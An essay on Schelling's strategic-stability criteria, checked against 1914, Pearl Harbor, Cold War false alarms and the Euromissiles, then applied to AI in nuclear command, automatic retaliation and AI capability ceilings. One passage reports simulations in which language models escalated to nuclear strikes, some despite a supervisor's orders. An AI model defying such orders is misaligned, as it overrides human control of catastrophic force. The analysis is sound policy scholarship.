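Schelling assumes in all his questions that the state of the weapons can itself make war more or less likely. In 1961 he and Halperin called the nature of military technology a "main determinant of the likelihood of war" and wrote that it had to some extent trapped both superpowers. Gavin thinks they were wrong. By his account, Schelling's generation feared that a surprise attack, an accident, a small conflict that grew, or an arms race could lead to a war nobody wanted. He finds little evidence that such military pressures have been a primary cause of modern wars. In his view, governments fight over political aims, and what they want to do with their weapons may matter more than which weapons they have.

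Jervis, who had more sympathy with arms control, came close to the same conclusion in 1991. He wrote that it is hard to find even one inadvertent war, meaning one in which both sides, immediately after it started, would have preferred to return to the peace they had just left. This test is strict because it excludes a war that two governments entered out of fear of each other's attack but wanted to win once the fighting had begun. Still, anyone who thinks mutual fear of attack often causes wars has to explain why clear examples are so scarce.

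### July 1914

The continental armies of 1914 relied on reservists, whom governments had to call up and send to the border by train. A country that started a few days late might have to fight a complete army before its own had assembled. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia was ready to fight, so when Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, German generals felt they had no time to spare. Germany mobilised on 1 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August. In the version that alarmed nuclear strategists, no government wanted a general war, but each one's precautions forced the next to act, much as each of Schelling's gunmen has to draw because the other might.

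Gavin reports that most historians now see the First World War as the result of deliberate political choices. The aims behind those choices did not come from railway timetables. Austria-Hungary decided to attack Serbia early in July, weeks before the general mobilisations, and Germany promised its support knowing that Russia might intervene. Some German leaders also thought that a war in 1914 would go better than one a few years later, when Russia would have finished rearming.

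The timetables may still have affected how far the war spread. Germany had no current plan for fighting Russia alone, so a crisis that began in the Balkans led it to attack France through Belgium, which brought in Britain. The timetables also left diplomats only days to negotiate. Gavin is sceptical even of this weaker claim, but it is enough for Schelling's criteria, which require only that forces that cannot wait make a bad crisis worse.

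Gavin writes that Schelling and his colleagues relied heavily on a distorted reading of how war began in 1914, whereas Jervis says the early arms-control literature did not mention it much. If Jervis is right, correcting the history weakens the theory less, which came mainly from thinking about bombers and missiles.

### Pearl Harbor

American strategists of the 1950s feared a Soviet attack "out of the blue" partly because they remembered Japan's attack on the US fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. Gavin argues that only the place was a surprise. The United States had demanded that Japan give up its alliance with Germany and Italy, its gains in Southeast Asia and its holdings in China, and all sides understood that this made war very likely. US officials thought an attack on the Philippines was more likely, and Japan did attack there a few hours after Hawaii. Germany's invasion of the Soviet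 Union in June 1941 also followed months of clear signs. Gavin concludes that true surprise attacks, unconnected to any political dispute, are extremely rare.

He is right, but political warning does not protect forces from tactical surprise. Despite months of warning signs, the German air force destroyed more than a thousand Soviet aircraft on the first day, most of them on the ground. An American president in 1958 could likewise have expected war for weeks and still lost most of his bombers in an hour.

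The United States moved its fleet from California to Hawaii in 1940, partly to deter Japan. The fleet was strong enough to threaten Japan's plans, but it was now within Japan's reach. The attack on Pearl Harbor is some evidence that exposed forces become the first target once a government has decided that war is coming. It is poor evidence that they start wars, because moving the fleet back would not have settled the dispute over China.

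### What peace is worth

Japan's decision also illustrates a gap that Jervis found in the standard analysis of crisis stability. Analysts compare the results of striking first and striking second, but leave out what a government expects if nobody strikes. A government that is content and hopeful may hold back even when its forces are vulnerable, while one that expects its position to get steadily worse may attack even if going first brings only a small advantage.

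Kent's costs of striking first and second, C₁ and C₂, make it possible to put rough numbers on this. Let P be the cost to a government of continued peace, on the same scale, and q the chance it gives to an enemy attack. Striking first then looks better than waiting if

C₁ < qC₂ + (1 − q)P

which means that q must be greater than (C₁ − P)/(C₂ − P). The table applies this to the two cases worked out earlier for Kent's index, one with exposed missiles and one with better-protected missiles. A negative cost means that the government values the peace it has.

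| Cost of continued peace, P | Chance of enemy attack at which striking first looks better: exposed missiles (C₁ = 0.46, C₂ = 0.98) | Better-protected missiles (C₁ = 0.81, C₂ = 0.875) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 59% | 94% |
| 0 | 47% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 89% |
| 0.6 | strikes even if it expects no attack | 76% |

Politics matters a great deal when missiles are exposed and much less when they are protected. A loss of 0.3 from staying at peace is about as bad as losing a third of everything the country values, and few governments have thought peace that bad. Japan may have come close after its main supplier cut off its oil. Protecting missiles would not remove such a government's grievance, but it would make acting on it far less attractive.

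Jervis also noted that arms-control theorists paid less attention to preventive war, in which a government attacks because it expects to be weaker later. The German leaders who preferred war in 1914 to war in 1917 reasoned this way. A limit that froze one side in a declining position could make preventive war more likely, even if it protected both sides' missiles.

### Whether there was an arms race

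Schelling's question about the arms race assumes that each side builds because the other does. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, complained that nobody had said clearly whether the two sides were supposed to be racing in budgets, launchers, warheads or explosive power. In the usual account, Americans overestimated future Soviet forces and built for the worst case, which led both sides to expand their forces.

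Wohlstetter tested this against 51 predictions of Soviet deployments that two American defence secretaries had given to Congress. The Soviet Union deployed more than the midpoint of the predicted range in 49 cases and more than the top in 42. Meanwhile, American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, fell from over $19 billion in the peak years before 1961 to under $7 billion in 1974. He thought it made little sense to speak of a race between countries "moving in quite different directions".

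In replies printed with his article, Halperin and Jeremy Stone pointed out that he had counted missiles, which Washington had underestimated, but left out Soviet MIRVs, accuracy and missile defences, which it had overestimated. Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, recalled that Washington had once expected some 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and at least 6,000 short-range ones. The Soviet Union had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. Nitze added that the inflated forecast was one reason the United States put MIRVs on its missiles, and that Moscow then decided against building the defences partly because of those MIRVs.

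In this case one side armed because of what it feared from the other, and the result was one of the most destabilizing weapons of the period. The spiral ended when the American reaction led the Soviet Union to cancel something. Wohlstetter therefore showed that total American forces did not spiral upward, but he did not show that the two sides ignored each other. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with him that the phrase misleads as much as it informs, but observed that each government watched the other's programmes almost desperately.

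Paul C. Warnke, another former Pentagon official, thought the argument about who was ahead was pointless. In 1975 he compared the superpowers to "apes on a treadmill", as his grandson recounts in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019). He proposed a form of tacit arms control in which the United States would suspend many of its new programmes and continue holding back if Moscow did the same. The proposal's weakness was that the Soviet buildup Wohlstetter had documented took place while American spending was already falling.

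Even a real arms race need not lead to war. Gavin points to the naval race between Britain and France in the mid-nineteenth century, the most intense of its time, which ended without a war between them. Wohlstetter cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in 1958 that competing in quality could be safer than competing in numbers, because governments could redirect money instead of spending more. The evidence that arms-race stability prevents war is therefore weak. A buildup matters more when it produces weapons that increase the reward for striking first, as MIRVs did.

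### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack appeared on the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles and aircraft. It showed over 200 incoming missiles launched from submarines. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard.

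Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the false alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within about a minute, officers noticed that satellites and radars were working normally and detecting no missiles. In less than six minutes they had established that the alarm was false. Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces went on higher alert, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's account is probably the better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks of the incident, though he had a reason to sound reassuring.

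Another false alarm followed in June 1980. A 46-cent chip apparently failed, and the displayed number of incoming missiles changed from its normal zero to 2 and then to 200. This time bomber crews started their engines. Brown warned Carter that an unrelated fault might cause another false alarm, but he was confident that the people reading the data would prevent anything irreversible.

The 1979 alarm shows that a warning system can report a convincing attack that does not exist, and that independent sensors can correct the error quickly. It does not show that war was close, or that officers would have been as calm in a crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that tensions were low, so some people doubted the warning from the start. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the political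 scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the same fault could have been far more dangerous during a confrontation, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment.

A simple calculation supports Sagan. Suppose a warning is a thousand times more likely during an attack than at other times. An officer who thought the chance of an attack that morning was one in a million should raise it to only about one in a thousand after the warning. If the officer had put the chance at one in a hundred, because the two countries were on the edge of war, the same warning should raise it to about 91 per cent. Political tension therefore makes faulty warning equipment more dangerous, and a force that can survive without acting on the warning is worth most when tension is high.

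Tension was high on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Soviet satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported that it was a false alarm. His judgment was good, but a different report would probably not have started a war. Soviet planners had concentrated on absorbing an attack and retaliating afterwards, and the Soviet military had established procedures for checking alarms. The decision to fire would have come only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Many later accounts therefore probably exaggerate when they credit Petrov with saving the world. The incident is better evidence for Schelling's view that forces should be able to wait than for the claim that one mistaken officer could have destroyed the world.

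In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior intelligence officers, soldiers and political leaders feared, to varying degrees, that the West might use such an exercise as cover for a first strike. American theorists were therefore not alone in fearing surprise attack. The documents do not show that anyone in Moscow was about to act on this fear, which had political as well as military causes.

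The absence of a nuclear war so far does not show how dangerous these episodes were. Even with a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war every year, the world would have had a 47 per cent chance of avoiding one for 75 years. Governments also spent much of that time making their forces harder to destroy, so the long peace might mean either that the danger was imaginary or that the precautions worked.

### Protecting allies

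Sometimes a government has a good reason to accept less stability. The United States could have deterred an attack on its own territory with a fairly modest retaliatory force, but it had also promised to defend Western Europe against larger conventional armies. That promise covered West Berlin, which lay a hundred miles inside East Germany and could not be held without nuclear weapons. West German leaders wanted to be sure that the Americans would use those weapons if necessary, and would use them on Warsaw Pact countries instead of on German soil.

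If the West Germans had stopped believing the American promise, they might have built their own bomb, which Gavin thinks could have led to war with the Soviet Union. The promise was easier to believe if an American first strike could destroy many Soviet weapons. This gave Washington a reason to keep some of the counterforce weapons that score badly on Schelling's criteria, and it could reasonably claim that they helped prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

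The dispute eased in 1963 through mostly unspoken bargains. The United States agreed to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union stopped pressing its demands on West Berlin. Gavin emphasises that this happened when American nuclear superiority was still overwhelming, and that relations broke down in the 1970s, after the two sides' forces had become more equal. He does not claim that stability caused the breakdown, but the sequence shows that a political settlement can come before a stable balance, and that a stable balance may not preserve good relations.

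### The stability-instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder described a further problem, now called the stability-instability paradox. If neither side can start a nuclear war without being destroyed, each may feel freer to start a smaller war. Gray, whom Jervis quotes, was among the strategists who concluded that the United States could not accept a balance so stable that it ruled out using strategic nuclear weapons first. In 1961, Schelling and Halperin had already accepted that reducing the danger of escalation might make local wars more likely, and thought this could be a reasonable trade-off.

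Schelling had already offered an answer in 1960. When both sides' forces are safe from attack, a threat of all-out war in response to a local invasion becomes hard to believe. But a threat of limited retaliation, such as one nuclear strike, may become easier to believe, because the enemy is less likely to mistake it for the start of an all-out attack, which would be suicidal. He admitted that such an exchange might still escalate until it destroyed both countries, but it only had to look safe enough, compared with all-out war, for the threat to be credible.

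Schelling applied this in July 1961, in a memo on Berlin that President Kennedy read during the crisis. He wrote that the purpose of using nuclear weapons would be to make Soviet leaders fear a general war, and that destroying the targets would be incidental. He did not say when to begin, though Gavin assumes he meant only after the West was clearly losing a conventional battle. Nitze thought this was foolish. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans then twelve, until one side decided to use its advantages for a first strike.

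Nitze's objection was particularly strong in 1961 because the United States did have such an advantage. Schelling's plan made more sense for two secure forces than for the forces that existed. But even between secure forces, limited retaliation frightens an enemy only if it could get out of control. Gavin is right that this advice conflicts with Schelling's work on arms control, where the aim is to prevent loss of control. The Johnson administration later tried a conventional version of the idea, bombing North Vietnam in measured steps to change its behaviour, and failed.

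Jervis thinks some of this danger cannot be removed, and that deterrence makes use of it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 against Moscow's wishes, and the incident helped convince Kennedy that the crisis had to end quickly. Jervis argues that if leaders came to believe crises were quite safe, they would take bolder risks and start more crises. He therefore expects arms control to limit itself at some point, though he did not think it had come close.

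### The Euromissiles

The SS-20, the hard-to-hit mobile missile that followed the 1972 agreements, entered service in 1976. It carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe but not the United States. Western Europeans worried that it would separate their security from America's, since the United States might not risk its own cities to answer an attack on theirs. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles from 1983 unless negotiations made this unnecessary. Huge protests followed in Western Europe. When the first missiles arrived in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

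The Pershing II was mobile too, and Gavin cites the historian Susan Colbourn's point that both missiles had qualities many experts considered stabilizing. He concludes that little about either was politically stabilizing. This is a good argument against judging stability by mobility alone, but it does not show that Schelling's other questions failed. One of them was whether leaders would have time to wait out a false alarm, and the Pershing II did badly on it because it was very accurate and could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. Missiles on trucks also have to leave their bases to be safe, and the other side may mistake this for preparation to attack.

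The five technical questions explain Soviet fear of the Pershing II better than they explain Western fear of the SS-20. The Soviet Union could already destroy Western European cities with older missiles, which were easier to attack. The SS-20 caused a crisis largely because it raised doubts about the American promise to defend Europe, and none of the questions covers promises to allies. NATO's response also had a political purpose. The Pershing II reassured the West German government and frightened Soviet leaders for much the same reason, which was that it could hit Soviet territory from West Germany.

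The 1987 treaty destroyed both kinds of missile, although this meant giving up weapons that were hard to attack. Jervis attributes the arms-control successes of those years less to clever technical proposals than to changes inside the Soviet Union under Gorbachev, which removed the enormous obstacles of the Brezhnev era.

### If politics is the main cause

Jervis argues that vulnerable weapons are dangerous only between governments that already have a serious quarrel. Nobody worried during the Cold War, for example, that British forces were vulnerable to an American attack. He adds that if relations are bad enough, war can occur even when the weapons are secure. Analysts therefore cannot use Schelling's criteria to estimate how likely a war is, but they may still be able to use them to judge which of two forces would be safer in the same quarrel.

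Suppose political disputes produce a grave crisis once every 20 years on average, and one in ten of these crises leads to nuclear war if forces are exposed, but only one in fifty if they are protected. Protecting the forces would cut the yearly risk of nuclear war from 0.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Settling half the disputes instead would cut it to 0.25 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and with different ones diplomacy might reduce the risk more than protection would. With the figures used here, the stability-instability paradox would cancel the benefit of protection only if protection made grave crises five times as common.

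Fear may also matter more in starting a nuclear war than the history of earlier wars suggests. Governments once started wars to gain territory or power, and some succeeded. Hardly any such gain would be worth an exchange of hydrogen bombs. Jervis concedes that when war is so destructive, it is hard to see how one could begin unless a government believed that war was inevitable and that striking first was better than striking second. He says this gives Schelling's theory "a large measure of validity", although politics will usually determine whether leaders come to believe war is inevitable.

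The opposite objection is that nuclear weapons deter so strongly that the details hardly matter. Gavin notes that China seemed fairly relaxed for decades with a small arsenal and two much stronger rivals. If a few surviving weapons are enough, precise ceilings may be a waste of effort. But this argument supports only the claim that forces need not be large. A few weapons can deter only if they survive an attack, and leaders need time to discover that an alarm is false, however many weapons they have.

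Anyone judging a limit should therefore look at the political dispute as well as the weapons. Cameron concludes that leaders should make arms control part of a wider strategy of political accommodation, and *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) draws on Hedley Bull to consider the technical and political sides of arms control together. Judging a limit this way means asking which ally it would alarm, whether it would leave a rival expecting to grow steadily weaker, and whether it would ease the dispute most likely to cause a crisis. For example, American negotiators who recommended mobile missiles in the 1970s could have asked whether a limit would alarm the West German government.

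## Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement restricts only this one use of AI and doesn't limit how many warheads or how much AI each country may have. Schelling's questions still apply, because AI can change how much a government would gain by striking first and how long its leaders could safely wait.

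### What governments have promised

The agreement between Biden and Xi is a single sentence, with no definitions and no inspectors. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, quotes it as a promise to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have gone further, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The United States used similar words in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. An AI that analyzes radar signals informs a decision without making it, so the British and French promise covers it, but the Biden-Xi agreement arguably does not.

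In December 2025 the General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which means China abstained. Three of the governments that voted against the resolution had previously promised human control, as had China.

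The resolution's breadth may be one reason, since it also urged them to publish their policies and explain how they would carry those out. American hostility to international rules on AI probably mattered too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step toward "centralized control over a critical technology".

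Governments discussed military AI several times in 2026 but settled little. In June the UN held its first meeting on the subject, a three-day "informal exchange" in Geneva (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen in November, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

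This understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control". Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). At the same summit, Trump, Xi and President Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of the weapons that remain. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

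### Warning

Computers already help detect missile attacks. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated and argues that AI could improve how they process, check and present information. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, said AI might identify threats more accurately but might also leave leaders less time to deliberate.

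Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time to decide depends on what they planned to do. Suppose a missile from a nearby submarine takes 15 minutes to arrive, analysts need eight minutes to confirm the launch, and an order to retaliate takes five minutes to carry out. The leader has two minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to two minutes, the leader has eight minutes instead of two.

Now suppose the analysts needed ten minutes. The government would have had no time to fire before the missile landed, so it would have had to plan on absorbing the attack and retaliating afterwards. With AI it too has eight minutes, and for the first time it can launch on warning, which means firing because its sensors report an attack, before anything has exploded. As a result, a false alarm can now start a war. Better warning is therefore safest when a government's forces can survive an attack without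 it, because the government can then use the extra minutes to check the report and get its bombers off the ground.

Keeping a person in charge helps less if that person believes whatever the machine reports. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns of this "automation bias", especially in leaders under stress. Suppose a system reports a nonexistent attack once every ten years and officers catch 99 per cent of these errors. An uncaught error then reaches the leaders about once in a thousand years. If the officers come to trust the system and catch only 90 per cent, an uncaught error reaches the leaders about once a century, and the system would have to make a tenth as many errors to return the risk to its earlier level. The 2024 promise permits both cases because a human still controls the decision.

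In 1979, NORAD's officers recognised a false alarm because separate satellites and radars showed no attack. An AI that merged every sensor into one assessment could remove that check unless officers could still see the separate readings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that the American plan for connecting its forces relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and that one of the plan's aims is to include nuclear command.

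### Targeting

Judged by Schelling's questions, AI that finds targets is bad for stability. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles and an attacker can destroy nine-tenths of those it locates. If the attacker can locate 20 at any moment, 82 missiles survive. If AI lets it locate 90, only 19 do. The country under threat may not know which figure is right, so it has reason to build more missiles and to fire early in a crisis. AI that located submarines would be worse still, though locating them looks much harder. The technology helps retaliation very little, since cities do not move. By Schelling's thought experiment, both sides should wish that nobody had it.

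A promise of human control doesn't reduce the danger that AI will help one side disarm the other. An attack on targets chosen by AI would be just as effective if a general approved every target and a president gave the order. The weapons would not have to be nuclear, either. Kimball fears that autonomous weapons might strike sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation, and he says India made such an attack during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan. India has denied hitting a nuclear site, but a government that wrongly believes its nuclear forces are under attack has the same reason to use them.

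### The case for an automatic reply

There is a serious argument for letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, though the idea may seem obviously wrong. It rests on Schelling's own concern with giving leaders time.

A first strike might kill the leaders, or cut them off from their forces, within minutes. If they fear that no retaliation would follow, they have a reason to launch on warning. A system that would retaliate without them removes that reason, because they can wait to see whether the alarm is real. Let r be the chance that the attack is real, s the chance that retaliation would happen even if they waited, F the cost they put on failing to retaliate, and M the cost of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching on warning looks better than waiting if

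r(1 − s)F > (1 − r)M

Suppose they consider M ten times as bad as F. If waiting would certainly prevent retaliation (s = 0), they launch when they are more than about 91 per cent sure the attack is real. A single warning during a grave crisis could make them roughly that sure, on the earlier false-alarm figures. If an automatic system makes retaliation 90 per cent likely even if they wait, they need to be more than 99 per cent sure before launching.

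The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, automated part of the process for launching nuclear weapons. It entered service in 1985, and the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the system had lost contact with the high command, the authority to launch passed automatically to officers in a deep bunker. They could send up rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, later argued that it made the country safer because a leader facing an uncertain warning could turn it on and wait. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) likewise calls it a fundamentally defensive system.

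Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not discourage an American attack. But it could still calm Soviet leaders, who knew about it. People arguing about automatic retaliation often confuse these two purposes, though only deterrence requires the adversary to know that the system exists.

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed an American equivalent in an article for *War on the Rocks*. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons might arrive before a president could detect the attack, choose a response and transmit the order. They said an AI system with responses decided in advance could do all three fast enough. Soon afterwards Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and wanted AI almost everywhere else in the armed forces, said the United States did not need such a system.

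This proposal is more dangerous than Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions and lost contact with headquarters, evidence that is very hard to produce by accident. A system meant to respond in the short time available may have to act while the missiles are still in the air, using the same uncertain signals that produce false alarms. In that case, leaders would no longer need to launch on warning only because the system would do it for them.

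### Error and loss of control

Nobody could show that an AI launch system was reliable enough. Suppose that without it, leaders would launch on a false alarm once in 500 years on average. Even if the system eliminated that danger, it would make war less likely only if it launched by mistake less often than that. To be 95 per cent confident of this from experience alone, engineers would have to run it for about 1,500 years without a mistaken launch. Simulations can produce years of test data much faster, but they cover only attacks that the designers thought of, and nobody has records of a real missile attack to check them against.

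Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which all five language models tested escalated conflicts, occasionally to nuclear weapons. In other simulations with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes despite a supervisor's orders not to. All of these models are much weaker than today's, so the results are poor evidence of how a current model would behave. They do illustrate how software can make the wrong choice while working, which is a different kind of failure from a chip fault.

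If leaders can stop an automated launch system when they learn that it has made a mistake, an enemy may find a way to stop it too. But making it impossible to stop would also prevent leaders from correcting the mistake. Perimeter's designers resolved this dilemma by keeping officers in the bunker, and Soviet officials rejected a version without people.

Because of those officers, Perimeter is better evidence for delegating authority to people in a safe place than for giving it to AI. Britain delegates more simply. Each of its hidden missile submarines carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. This arrangement gives the prime minister much the same reason to wait as an automatic system would. The case for automation is strongest for a country that has no such submarines and has good reason to fear for its leaders.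 North Korea fits that description, and its 2022 law calls for an "automatic and immediate" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, though the law does not say that a machine would order the strike.

A government could also use automation to threaten others. Schwartz and Horowitz asked members of the British parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO came to its aid. Such threats are normally hard to believe, since carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when a computer would carry it out. We can't know from a survey how a cabinet would behave, and a real Russian government would also have to convince NATO that it could not switch the computer off. Still, the experiment shows why a government might want such a machine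 even if its weapons could survive a first strike. A machine that fires when foreign troops cross a border would make almost any local clash a possible cause of nuclear war.

### Whether the promise could last

A ban on automatic launch therefore looks good for stability, at least for countries with forces that can survive an attack. Whether states could maintain it is a separate question. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre study past limits on weapons and group the factors behind their success into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how governments themselves weigh a weapon's military value against how inhumane, indiscriminate or destabilizing it seems. Feasibility depends on whether a limit is clear, whether states can comply with it, whether others can verify their compliance, and how many states have to join.

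Desirability in this sense, meaning how much governments want a limit, differs from Schelling's test of whether the limit improves stability. A ban on MIRVs in 1970 would have improved stability, but neither superpower wanted it enough. Governments' preferences make a limit on automatic launch easier to reach, because few leaders want to give a machine the most important decision they could ever make. Lamberth and Scharre also find that limits succeed most often when the weapon is not especially valuable.

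The core of the promise, that no machine may order a launch, is simple and fairly clear. Lamberth and Scharre report that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, which agrees with Schelling's preference for simple tacit limits. The term "human control" is much vaguer, because it could describe a president who spends an hour questioning advisers or one who accepts a computer's recommendation in 30 seconds. Kimball complains that governments have not agreed on any definitions.

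States should be able to comply with this limit. Lamberth and Scharre cite the restraint on bombing cities early in the Second World War as a warning, because it collapsed after German aircraft hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin in return. A state is less likely to build an automatic launch system by mistake, particularly if firing a missile still requires people to turn keys. It might more easily come to rely on AI advice that nobody has time to question. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and two or three of them could make a useful start.

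The main weakness of this limit is that it is hard to verify. Lamberth and Scharre use it as an example of a limit where an adversary would probably be unable to observe compliance. Inspectors would need access to a state's most secret systems, and what they learned might help in an attack on its command. Even then, the state could change its software after they left. Constant monitoring of the software might catch this, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that a harmless update on the eve of a conflict could then set off an alarm. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as the neutrons a warhead gives off, and that AI has no equivalent. Building the human step into hardware, for instance with a switch that no software can operate, would make inspection easier, though inspectors would still have to know that there was no way to launch without that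 step.

Reciprocity, which Lamberth and Scharre consider the main reason that states comply, is also weak here, since states can't respond to a violation they can't see. But the promise does well on Schelling's question about cheating, because a cheater would usually gain little. A secret automatic system frightens no one, and if it fails, its owner is among the first to suffer. Announcing the system might frighten people, but it would also reveal the violation. For most nuclear powers, the promise can probably survive without inspectors because it forbids something they did not want to do. It could still be worth having. Lamberth and Scharre note that a ban can be easier before armed forces come to depend on the technology, and that one successful limit often leads to another.

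### Limits that others could see

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other AI or nuclear questions. Lamberth and Scharre think a ban on all military AI is unworkable because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Because software can't be seen, they suggest limiting physical features or outward behaviour instead. States worried about swarms of intelligent armed drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI, much as Cold War treaties banned certain missiles regardless of warhead. A ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed submarines would work the same way. States could also agree on how autonomous ships must behave near other vessels, in an agreement modelled on the 1972 Soviet-American agreement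 on incidents at sea.

Negotiators have made little progress on autonomous weapons in general. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that UN talks in November ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, but that Russian opposition had weakened this commitment.

Other proposals need little or no verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends that every nuclear-armed state examine its own systems for ways that AI could cause an accident or an unauthorised launch. Each state could do this alone, and would benefit even if the others did nothing. Kimball asks for a binding commitment to human control, regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and "firebreaks", which are automatic barriers that would stop an AI's actions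 from leading to nuclear escalation. Audits would run into the same secrecy as inspections, but firebreaks would avoid this problem because each state could build its own.

Kimball also wants states to stop planning for prompt retaliation, which would probably do more for stability than any measure aimed at AI. Leaders who do not have to fire within minutes have time to question an AI's warning and little reason to automate their response. This is safe only for a government whose weapons and chain of command can survive an attack. Their survival depends partly on how well rivals learn to find mobile missiles, which promises of human control do not limit.

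## Ceilings on the computing power and capability of AI

The promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons do not limit how powerful AI may become, and many people who build AI now want such a limit. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

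### What moving first could mean

With AI, moving first could mean racing to a lead so large that no rival could catch up. It could also mean attacking a rival's AI project before it succeeds, or using AI to disarm a rival, for example by finding its mobile missiles.

The danger of an AI race depends largely on whether the winner could disarm the loser. A country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate after a rival builds better AI, unless that AI can find the submarines, stop their warheads or cut them off from their commanders. Without those abilities, the rival's lead costs the country wealth and influence but gives it little new reason to start a war. If the country's leaders expect the rival's AI to gain any of those abilities soon, they may prefer to act while their missiles still work. A ceiling on AI therefore helps stability between states if it prevents leads that would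 let one state disarm another, or makes them develop slowly.

Most of the ceilings now under discussion aim mainly to stop people from losing control of AI, rather than to improve military stability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that the world must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI while nobody is able to check it. That danger would exist even if there were only one country.

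The aims of keeping AI controllable and keeping the military balance stable can conflict. A higher equal ceiling on missiles can make both sides safer because more missiles survive an attack. A higher equal ceiling on AI gives both sides systems that are harder to control, so Schelling's argument for high ceilings does not apply to the danger of losing control. A low ceiling might keep every system controllable but still make governments nervous if either could break it within weeks.

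### What the proposals would limit

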